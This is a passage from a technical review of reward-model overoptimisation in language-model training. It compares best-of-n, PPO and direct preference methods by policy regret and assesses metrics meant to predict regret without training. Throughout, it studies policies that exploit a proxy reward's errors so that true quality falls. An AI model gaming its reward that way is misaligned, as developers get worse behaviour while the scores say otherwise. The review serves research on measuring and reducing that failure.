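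There is a precedent for using a common reference in inverse reinforcement learning. The stochastic EVD used by Sanghvi and colleagues has the same comparator for every algorithm, so it measures total shortfall and can be compared across algorithms in a way that regret can't.

### Settings, tuning and compute

Even the total shortfall depends on how much effort each method gets. Wen and colleagues require the same hyperparameters for the two runs behind each NDR value, which is possible because both runs use the same algorithm. Best-of-n and PPO can't be matched this way because they have different hyperparameters, such as n for best-of-n and the learning rate for PPO.

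The same setting can affect two training methods differently. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GRPO, which samples new responses during training. It tested both methods at the same four values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, and checked how often the model kept to a required output format. Low values led to serious failures with DPO. With GRPO, every badly formatted response immediately earned a negative reward, which kept the policy within the format. A comparison at a low β would therefore have favoured GRPO because of formatting failures that a different β might have prevented. Even closely related methods can need different values of β. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), several variants of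 offline preference training all performed best at the same KL divergence, but each reached it with a different β.

Tuning each method separately is closer to what developers do, but the result then depends on how many settings the experimenter tries for each method and how they choose one. Choosing by gold score uses information developers don't have, and it helps most where the gold score varies most between settings.

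Unequal tuning is acceptable if it favours the method that loses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The offline version learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the current policy generates new pairs throughout training and a proxy preference model picks the winners. They varied the learning rate, β and the number of steps for the offline version, but used one configuration for the online version. The online version still did better, so a lack of offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. However, earlier work had tuned the online configuration extensively on one of the four tasks.

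Equal compute is the natural basis for comparison if the developer has a fixed compute budget, but it is hard to decide what to count. PPO uses a lot of compute once, whereas best-of-n uses extra compute for every answer. Suppose a PPO run takes as much compute as generating 10 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per answer, so its total extra compute, ignoring scoring, is lower than PPO's for about the first 670,000 answers and higher after that. The gold-trained run shouldn't count towards either method's compute, because only the experimenter needs it.

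When methods perform equally well, differences in compute can be large enough to decide between them. In one of Sanghvi and colleagues' tests, where a car has to climb out of a valley, all the algorithms did about equally well once they had around 400 demonstrations. Training took about 4,200 seconds with the slowest and 190 with the fastest. Tang and colleagues say that compute was not their main basis of comparison, although online methods usually need more of it. Online IPO did better in their results, but this doesn't show that it is the better use of a given compute budget.

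### KL divergence and proxy score as yardsticks

Another option is to compare policies that have the same KL divergence from the initial policy. This measure applies to any method that changes the probabilities of responses, and Tang and colleagues treat it as each method's budget.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and later fell at much higher KL divergences with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, than with best-of-n. Their explanation is that best-of-n always searches close to the initial policy, while each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. In practice, the KL ranges of the two methods hardly overlap. Some of the PPO runs mentioned earlier exceeded a KL divergence of 150, which best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ responses per prompt to reach.

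Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, even though it gives clean trends within one method. Changes unrelated to reward can also increase the KL divergence. Suppose the initial policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and the only effect of training is that it opens every answer that way. The KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6, about the same as for best-of-270, yet the answers are no better. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence.

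The objection is weaker against Tang and colleagues' comparison, because online and offline IPO have the same loss function and differ only in where the responses come from. Still, the offline version may waste more of its KL divergence, since its loss controls only the probabilities of the two responses in each stored pair, and the probabilities of all others can drift. Comparing each version's best policy, whatever its KL divergence, avoids this problem. The online version's best policy beat the offline version's on all four datasets, by more for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat.

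Proxy score is another possible basis for comparison, because PPO and best-of-n both optimize it. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' gold-score curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL divergence. However, PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. Which method looks better therefore depends on the proxy score at which they are compared.

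Comparing the same runs at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy score can also give different results. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, as noted earlier, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. At a given proxy score, the policies trained with the penalty look worse while the gold score is still rising, because they have moved less far from the initial policy.

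Proxy score works for comparing two proxy-trained policies, but not for choosing the gold-trained comparator. A gold-trained run optimises the gold score. Matching runs by the score they optimise would pair a proxy-trained policy whose proxy score has risen by $s$ with a gold-trained policy whose gold score has risen by $s$. The resulting "regret" would be

$$\frac{s - P}{s}$$

This measure is the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a share of the rise in proxy score. The gap can be large even when the true regret is zero.

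### Best-of-n against PPO

Wen and colleagues measured regret for two methods on the same reward models, which is rarely done. They calculated NDR for all 90 of their gold-proxy pairs, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty. PPO produced more extreme values.

PPO's values may be more extreme partly because it exploits reward model errors more. Wen and colleagues describe PPO as the more aggressive optimiser and best-of-n as more local and stable. But the features of PPO described earlier would also spread out the values: NDR can exceed 1, training runs vary at random, and identical settings can move two policies by very different distances. One gold-trained policy with a small gain would also inflate the ratios of all nine proxies tested against it. The paper doesn't report the PPO gains behind the ratios, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributes. More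 extreme values also don't imply a higher average regret, since values far above 1 are extreme too.

Wen and colleagues also note that neither set of NDR values is obviously symmetric, so model 1 may be a good proxy for model 2 even if model 2 is a poor proxy for model 1. If all scores were normally distributed, best-of-n NDR would equal the correlation between the two models' scores, which is the same in both directions. The asymmetry under best-of-n therefore suggests that the errors have a more complicated structure. Under PPO, a single weak training run could produce the asymmetry by itself.

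A proper comparison would report the gains of the gold-trained and proxy-trained policies under both best-of-n and PPO for each gold-proxy pair. All four gains are on the gold model's scale, so we can calculate the loss due to each method and the loss due to the proxy under each method without further training.

### Regret without a separate reward model

DPO has no proxy reward model that one could replace with a gold model. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalised problem, in which a response's probability is its initial probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving this for the reward gives

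$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on that difference. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as an implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14, which the formula converts to a 53% probability that annotators pick the chosen response. Further training raises this probability.

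The obvious gold-trained counterpart to a DPO policy is another policy trained with DPO on the same pairs, but with the gold model labeling the winners. Regret then measures the loss in performance from wrong labels, but not from having few pairs, because both runs use the same pairs. PPO's regret does include the loss from limited data, since the gold-trained PPO policy receives a correct score for every response it generates, while the proxy was trained on a limited dataset.

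An invented example shows how much the comparator matters. Suppose a policy trained with DPO on noisy labels gains 0.9:

| Comparator | Its gain | Regret of the DPO policy | Causes of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the same pairs with gold labels | 1.2 | 25% | Wrong labels |
| DPO on new pairs from the current policy with gold labels | 1.8 | 50% | Wrong labels and a limited, fixed dataset |
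| PPO on the gold reward | 2.2 | 59% | All of these, plus the difference between DPO and PPO |

The 25% is not comparable to a regret of 30% for PPO, as Gao and colleagues' experiment shows. Their proxies learned from gold labels, so if we defined regret for PPO as the loss from wrong labels, as we did for DPO in the top row, it would be zero in all their runs. They measured the effect of limited data and model size.

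Tang and colleagues' offline policies also learned directly from gold-labelled pairs, so their regret from wrong labels is zero by definition. The online policies learned from a proxy preference model, which was trained on those pairs and made mistakes. The online policies still performed better, much as method A outperformed method B.

### Overoptimisation in direct methods

Researchers disagree about whether a method without a separate reward model can overoptimise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that DPO does not overoptimise, because the policy never explores responses that a reward model might overrate.

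*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, and ran each with seven values of β. GPT-4 took the place of a gold reward model, comparing each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The policy's win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was low enough to let the policy move far from the reference model, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC, and the smallest model was more prone to it than the larger two.

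Part of the explanation is that preference pairs contain no information about most responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely (if they were equally likely to begin with). A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so can one that almost always gives the third. Tang and colleagues observed a related effect in real training runs. The probability of the winning responses in the dataset fell over time, most clearly with the offline version, so probability must have moved to other responses.

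Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4 win rates well. Rafailov and colleagues report that its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, and Gao and colleagues found that shape for best-of-n. The fits therefore support overoptimisation in direct methods, but don't show whether these methods more closely resemble reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

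These win rates don't measure policy regret. The policies learned from human choices, but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the shortfall may reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators. There was also no policy trained on GPT-4's judgements for comparison. Repeating the runs on training pairs relabelled by GPT-4 would have provided one.

The reference policy cancels when one compares two methods by average reward, but not when one compares them by win rate, because a policy may do better than a rival against one opponent and worse against another. Tang and colleagues used a gold preference model as the judge and a policy trained online against that model as the common opponent, so a win rate of 50% means that a policy is as good as this opponent. Ratios of win-rate gains are also hard to interpret, because a rise from 40% to 50% may not represent the same improvement as one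 from 80% to 90%.

### What comparisons of direct and reward-model methods have found

Tang and colleagues then investigated why offline training did worse. They saved all the pairs an online run had generated, with the proxy's labels, then shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This policy saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, mistakes included, so the proxy's errors can't explain any difference between them. It still fell well short of the online policy on three of the datasets, but came much closer on the general chat dataset. Most of the shortfall from offline training was therefore method loss.

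In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization*, by contrast, DPO improved on the 7-billion-parameter starting model and outperformed PPO, which overoptimised severely. The two findings are compatible because Tang and colleagues looked at whole curves, including each method's best point, whereas a PPO run far past its peak can perform worse than almost any other method. PPO and online IPO are also different algorithms.

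Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a theoretical account of when each approach wins. They value policies by the true reward minus a KL penalty, and first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. What matters then is whether the models are flexible enough:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
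|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy model can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF and DPO fail in different parts of the decomposition. If the reward model is too simple, RLHF optimises the wrong reward. Training on the true reward would fix this, so the loss comes from the proxy reward and counts as regret. If the policy model is too simple, DPO can produce a worse policy than the best one the model can represent, even with unlimited correct data. DPO on gold labels would have the same problem, so the loss comes from the method and regret is zero. Comparing the two by regret would therefore count RLHF's characteristic failure but miss DPO's.

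*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of the second failure, with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. When one pair of responses accounted for 50 of the 60 comparisons, DPO lowered the initial policy's average true reward to 0.895 and IPO lowered it to 0.969. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO raised it to 1.17. Only the frequency of the comparisons differed, which wouldn't affect an algorithm that optimises the true reward directly.

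Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage with limited data when the true reward depends on only a few features of a response. If $k$ of $d$ features matter and there are $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model can achieve roughly $k \log d / n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, DPO would need about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constant factors. The result relies on a reward learning method designed to find a solution with few features, which ordinary reward model training is not.

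Regret comparisons also depend on how well the data covers the possible responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that guarantees for DPO require data that covers the responses of every policy the method might produce. Their alternative trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the policies agree. In a simplified setting, its guarantee requires good coverage for only a single policy. A ranking of DPO and PPO on one preference dataset may therefore not hold on another with different coverage, even if the gold model and settings stay the same.

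### Matching the comparison to the claim

The table lists claims a study might make about methods A and B, with the comparison that would support each. All gains are measured in gold reward.

| Claim | Comparison | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A produces a better policy from this proxy | Gains of the two proxy-trained policies | Tuning effort and how the experimenter chose the settings |
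| A makes better use of correct scores | Gains of the two gold-trained policies | The same |
| A's users would benefit from a better reward model | A's gold-trained and proxy-trained gains at the same settings | Both gains, not just the regret |
| A is less sensitive to the proxy's errors | Regret of A and B where their gold-trained gains are equal | Curves over a range of optimisation |
| A gains more for each unit of distance from the initial policy | Proxy-trained gains at equal KL divergence | The best gain of each method at any KL divergence |
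| A turns proxy score into gold score more reliably | Proxy-trained gains at equal proxy score | The range of proxy scores that both methods reach |
| A is a better use of a compute budget | Proxy-trained gains at equal total compute | The number of answers the policy will give in use |
| Wrong labels harm a direct method | The method on the same pairs with original and gold labels | The number of pairs and the share of labels that differ |
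| A direct method beats PPO on a given preference dataset | Gains of both, with PPO's reward model trained on the same pairs | Gains throughout training, so that readers can see any peak |

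## Predicting regret without training policies

Measuring regret takes at least two optimised policies, and a developer with twenty candidate reward models would have to train twenty-one policies. A test that uses only stored responses would save a lot of compute if it ranked reward models in the same order as regret does. Researchers check such a test by running it on reward models whose regret they already know and correlating its scores with the regret. They have checked ranking accuracy most often.

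### What accuracy should imply about regret

Suppose a proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Accuracy then exactly determines regret under best-of-n. The derivation below uses only two standard facts about normal distributions and does not come from a paper.

Let $r$ be the correlation between gold and proxy scores. If we draw two random responses to a prompt, the difference in their gold scores and the difference in their proxy scores also have correlation $r$. The proxy ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. For normal variables with mean zero, the probability of this is

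$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For regret, measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages. A response with a proxy score of $z$ has an average gold score of $rz$. Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ random scores. The response that the proxy picks has an average proxy score of $m_n$ and therefore an average gold score of $r\,m_n$, while the gold model's pick averages $m_n$. Dividing the two gains gives

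$$\text{NDR} = \frac{r\,m_n}{m_n} = r = \sin\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Since $m_n$ cancels, regret is the same for every n above 1.

| Accuracy | NDR | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 69% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 19% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5% |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% removes 28 points of regret, and raising it from 80% to 90% removes only 14.

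The accuracy in this formula is for random pairs of responses from the initial policy. The same proxy can have a very different accuracy on other pairs. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, accuracy is 75% on random pairs, 92% on pairs whose gold scores are two standard deviations apart, and 64% on pairs half a standard deviation apart. The regret is 29% in all three cases, so predicting it from a benchmark score requires knowing how far apart the gold scores of the benchmark's responses are.

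Wen and colleagues make the same assumptions about the noise but derive a different quantity, which they call the degree of overoptimisation. It is a policy's gold reward divided by the same policy's proxy reward, and it equals $r^2$. At 75% accuracy it is 0.5, whereas NDR is 0.71. It is not a form of regret, because it involves no gold-trained policy. The name is also misleading, since a higher value means less overoptimisation. (Their formula for accuracy contains an integral that they evaluate numerically. The arcsine formula above is its exact solution.)

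When Wen and colleagues plotted this quantity against accuracy for their best-of-n results, some gold-proxy pairs lay far from the predicted curve, possibly because Wen and colleagues had normalised the scores first. If they gave both models' scores a standard deviation of 1, the measured ratio should equal $r$, not the $r^2$ used for the predicted curve.

The other evidence against simple noise doesn't depend on this detail. With normal noise and a positive $r$, the gold score keeps rising as n grows. This roughly happened when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score eventually fell for nearly all the proxies, even though some of these gold-proxy pairs were about as accurate as pairs in the first group.

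### How well accuracy predicted regret

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on the original response pairs in RewardBench and regret on the benchmark's prompts. The table shows how well accuracy agreed with NDR. Positive values mean that more accurate proxies tended to have less regret.

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
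| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Kendall correlations mean that accuracy and NDR ranked the same case as better in about 83% of pairs for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

Mean reciprocal rank concerns only the most accurate proxy for each gold model. That proxy scores 1 if its policy is the best of the nine, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A randomly chosen proxy would average 0.31. The most accurate proxy was therefore a much better choice than a random one, but often not the best.

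If the noise model were exact, the Spearman correlation for best-of-n would be 1. Instead, proxies with almost the same accuracy had clearly different regrets. Variation between training runs may explain some of the scatter under PPO, but not under best-of-n, which involves no training.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty makes PPO's regret easier to predict, using the same reward models:

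| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

They conclude that a moderate penalty strengthens the correlation because it makes PPO more local and stable. The evidence for this is weak. The unexplained gap of 0.126 between the first row and the main result is two thirds of the range of correlations in the table. The Pearson correlation, which uses values instead of ranks, differs in the opposite direction, at 0.698 in the penalty experiment and 0.640 in the main one.

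The mean reciprocal rank fell steadily as the penalty grew, and at a penalty of 0.10 it was not much better than random choice. A developer who only wanted to pick the best reward model would have gained nothing from the higher Spearman correlation.

### Which comparisons to include in the test

Accuracy does not always predict regret best when the test responses come from the model that the developer is going to train. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four models, one of which was the initial policy. The initial policy's responses gave the highest correlation of the four between accuracy and regret for PPO (0.648), but the lowest for best-of-n (0.644). For best-of-n, RewardBench's own mixture of responses gave a higher correlation than any of the four, at 0.753.

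The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score, divided the ranking into bins, and drew the better and worse response of each test pair from chosen bins. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted regret best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle.

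Their explanation is that PPO optimises more aggressively, so its policies produce responses good enough that only the top of the ranking matters. This makes sense for PPO but is less convincing for best-of-n. Best-of-1,280 also keeps only the response with the highest proxy score, so errors near the top should matter there too.

Accuracy on one type of prompt can be a poor predictor of regret on another. Under best-of-n, NDR on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. Matching the categories didn't help with PPO, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with NDR on maths prompts. Accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor of NDR for every category except code. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because a single policy learns from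 all of them.

PPO was also more sensitive to wording. As GPT-4o paraphrased a larger share of the test prompts without changing their meaning, the Spearman correlation weakened steadily for PPO but changed less for best-of-n.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs to compare per prompt, raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between random draws of the two-response test sets. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, but this advantage shrank as the test set grew.

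The advantage also depends on the cost of annotation. Ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, so Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons. Extra responses still helped with best-of-n, with diminishing returns when the budget was small. They made no significant difference with PPO.

With very large test sets, the correlation levelled off below 1, so sampling error in accuracy can't be the whole problem. Wen and colleagues also tried alternatives to accuracy on five responses per prompt, including Bo5, the average of each prompt's best-of-5 gain ratio. Bo5 nearly measures regret itself, but under far less optimisation. Its correlation with NDR at n = 1,280 was still just 0.666, about the same as for accuracy. Ratios for single prompts are unstable, as explained earlier, which may be part of the reason. It may also be that regret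 under light optimisation doesn't determine regret under heavy optimisation, as with proxies B and C.

### Counting only the errors that affect training

Shang and colleagues used their theory of harmless and helpful errors to design harm-aware ranking accuracy, a metric that ignores some wrong rankings.

Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt have an average proxy score of 2.0. In a test pair for this prompt, the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the policy is unlikely to move towards the rejected response. Training generally lowers the probability of responses that score below the policy's average. If the preferred response had scored 2.5 and the rejected one 3.0, both metrics would count an error.

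Harm-aware accuracy requires samples from the policy to estimate the policy's average score, but no gold scores beyond the preference labels. If the test responses are much worse than the policy's own, nearly all the rejected ones will score below that average under any reasonable reward model. The metric will then be close to 100% for every candidate and can't distinguish between them.

Shang and colleagues tested the metric with the 13 public reward models and four small language models described earlier. They trained the language models with RLOO and, for each one, correlated accuracy with the gain in gold reward. This gain ranks the reward models in the same order as NDR, as long as training on the gold reward helps.

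They also calculated what a developer would lose by relying on the metric. If $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain that any of the reward models produced and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the one with the highest accuracy, the selection regret is

$$\frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

The paper simply calls this "regret", but it is different from policy regret. Suppose three proxies produce gains of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, training on the gold reward would produce a gain of 2.0, and the second proxy is the most accurate. Choosing it gives a selection regret of 10% and a policy regret of 55%. A perfect metric would bring the selection regret down to 0, but the policy regret would still be 50%, because none of the three proxies is good. In general,

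$$\text{NDR}_{\text{chosen}} = (1 - \text{selection regret}) \times \text{NDR}_{\text{best}}$$

Selection regret also depends on the set of candidates. If someone adds a better reward model and the metric doesn't select it, selection regret rises even though the developer ends up with the same policy.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain than ordinary accuracy did, and it led to lower selection regret. However, the correlations for all versions of accuracy were below 0.4, and some were negative. Shang and colleagues also gave more weight to responses that the initial policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help. The results were similar with other prompts, a different gold model, GRPO, and a GPT model judging the finished policies. Scores on RewardBench2 predicted the gains markedly less well than accuracy on comparisons from the training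 prompts did.

### Why the correlations differ between studies

The correlation of 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO may be compatible with the values below 0.4 that Shang and colleagues found. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Repeating the experiment with four language models reduces the uncertainty less than four independent experiments would, because all four use the same 13 reward models.

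If the difference is real, the most likely reason is how the reward models within each set differ from one another. Suppose that differences in accuracy produce a standard deviation of 10 points in regret across a set, and all other differences between the reward models produce 9 points. The correlation between accuracy and regret then has a magnitude of 0.74. It drops to 0.49 if the other differences produce 18 points instead, or if they stay at 9 but the reward models have more similar accuracies, so that accuracy produces only 5 points.

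In Wen and colleagues' main design, the reward models differ only in the share of flipped labels. Flipped labels both lower accuracy and compress the scores, so accuracy also reflects how compressed the scores are. The 13 public reward models differ in many ways at once, and one can be accurate but have compressed scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to a policy's responses trains it slowly, even if it ranks them perfectly.

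A narrow range of accuracies probably doesn't explain the low correlations, since the public models have widely varying benchmark scores. But it may explain a result from one of Wen and colleagues' side experiments, which trained reward models on overlapping portions of one dataset. Accuracy predicted best-of-n regret much less well there than in the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models trained on overlapping data were too similar.

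The two studies also used different training algorithms, and only Shang and colleagues used a KL penalty and normalised rewards. A study could separate these causes by training policies on both sets of reward models with the same algorithm.

### Reward models from a different lineage

Benchmark scores can predict the results of best-of-n well but fail to predict those of PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so random scores would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other abilities. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

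This high figure is partly due to a favourable set-up. The 16 responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a relatively weak language model. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but these gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model mattered less.

For PPO, they trained the same weak model with 17 reward models. They report results on nine tests of ability, where the model scored 54.1 before training. The scores after training show whether the benchmark identifies the reward models that train good policies, but they don't give policy regret because they aren't gold rewards.

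| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, trained on data similar to the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
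| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they were among the worst for PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score of all 17 reward models raised the policy's score by 0.4 points, from 54.1 to 54.5, while the best reward model for PPO raised it by 6.6. Choosing by benchmark score would have given a selection regret of 94% for PPO and 0% for best-of-16.

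Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. The two lineages in their experiment are closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same base model. The low scores persisted when the researchers reduced the KL penalty. Reward models slightly favored text from their own base model or its relatives, which may have contributed to the low scores.

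The evidence for the effect of lineage consists of three reward models and one initial policy. Correlations across the whole set are even more fragile. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the paper's results, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The benchmark can detect a badly broken reward model, but among the nine well-matched ones, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score had practically no effect on the policy.

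### Checking a reward model's reasons

Generative reward models write assessments, so a test can also check their reasons. *R-Align* does this with a fidelity score, which gives a reward model credit for a comparison only if it picks the right response and its assessment mentions the main reasons in a reference assessment. For example, a reward model gets no credit for preferring a response because of its bullet points if the reason in the reference is that the response is more sympathetic. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference assessments and judged whether the reasons matched. On 53 examples, its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

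This test distinguishes Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the two similarly accurate reward models from the start of the report. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Across all reward models in the experiment, HelpSteer3 accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. Two other benchmarks showed a similar difference.

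These correlations appear to rest on only seven reward models, and one of them accounts for most of the difference. Without RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, the paper's results for the remaining six give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score did flag the reward model that failed, but we can't tell from one failure how reliably it would flag others. The remaining models also come from only two base models, and two of the six were trained with a method that rewards sound reasons, so some of the correlation may reflect other effects of that method.

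### Distances between reward functions

A different approach is to compare the proxy with the true reward directly. Subtracting one from the other can mislead, as in the earlier example of doubled rewards. Potential shaping causes the same problem. It adds reward when an agent reaches a promising state and subtracts that reward when the agent leaves, which can speed up learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

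Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

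Two reward functions that differ only by scaling, an added constant or shaping have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

EPIC finds the standard form by averaging over states and actions drawn independently, so it can include steps that are physically impossible, such as a car jumping across town. A learned reward function may give these steps arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DARD, which uses a model of the environment to restrict the average to steps that are at least approximately possible.

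*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik et al., 2024) defines a family of distances that also do not depend on how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

These distances are attractive because they come with guarantees. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance is small, the optimal policy for the proxy can't lose much true reward. Their bound is the distance multiplied by a factor that is larger when the optimal policies take some step much more often than it occurs in the sample. STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A large STARC distance therefore means that some policy that looks like an improvement under the proxy loses a lot of true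 reward.

A low average error gives weaker protection against high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret.

These guarantees concern the value of the policies a proxy prefers, whereas policy regret in RLHF depends on the policy that a limited amount of training produces. A proxy with a lower EPIC distance can therefore have higher regret. In the earlier worked example, proxy A has an EPIC distance of 0 because its scores are exactly half the true rewards, and proxy B has a distance of 0.25 if we weight the responses by their initial probabilities. Yet proxy A had a regret of 53%, compared with 30% for proxy B. Shang and colleagues argue more generally that errors that change the order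 of policies can be harmless or helpful during training, and that changes that preserve the order can slow training down.

These distances are hard to apply to language models because they all require the true reward as a function, whereas accuracy needs only preference labels. An experiment can use a gold reward model as the true reward, but the regret bounds are still too loose to be useful. Suppose the optimal policy always gives a certain 100-token answer, and the initial policy produces each token of it with probability one half. The optimal policy is then about $10^{30}$ times as likely to give that answer as the initial policy is, and the bound multiplies the EPIC distance by a factor that large.

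The EPIC distance becomes simple if we treat a whole response as one action. Shaping can then only add the same constant to every score for a prompt, so the distance depends only on the correlation between gold and proxy scores among responses to the same prompt. With the normally distributed noise from the start of this section, best-of-n regret is $1 - \rho$, or $2D^2$. Wen and colleagues calculated this correlation over five responses per prompt and averaged it across prompts. It predicted NDR about as well as accuracy on the same responses did, with Spearman correlations of 0.663 against 0.656 for best-of-n and 0.685 against 0.671 for PPO.

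## What a synthetic result says about human preferences

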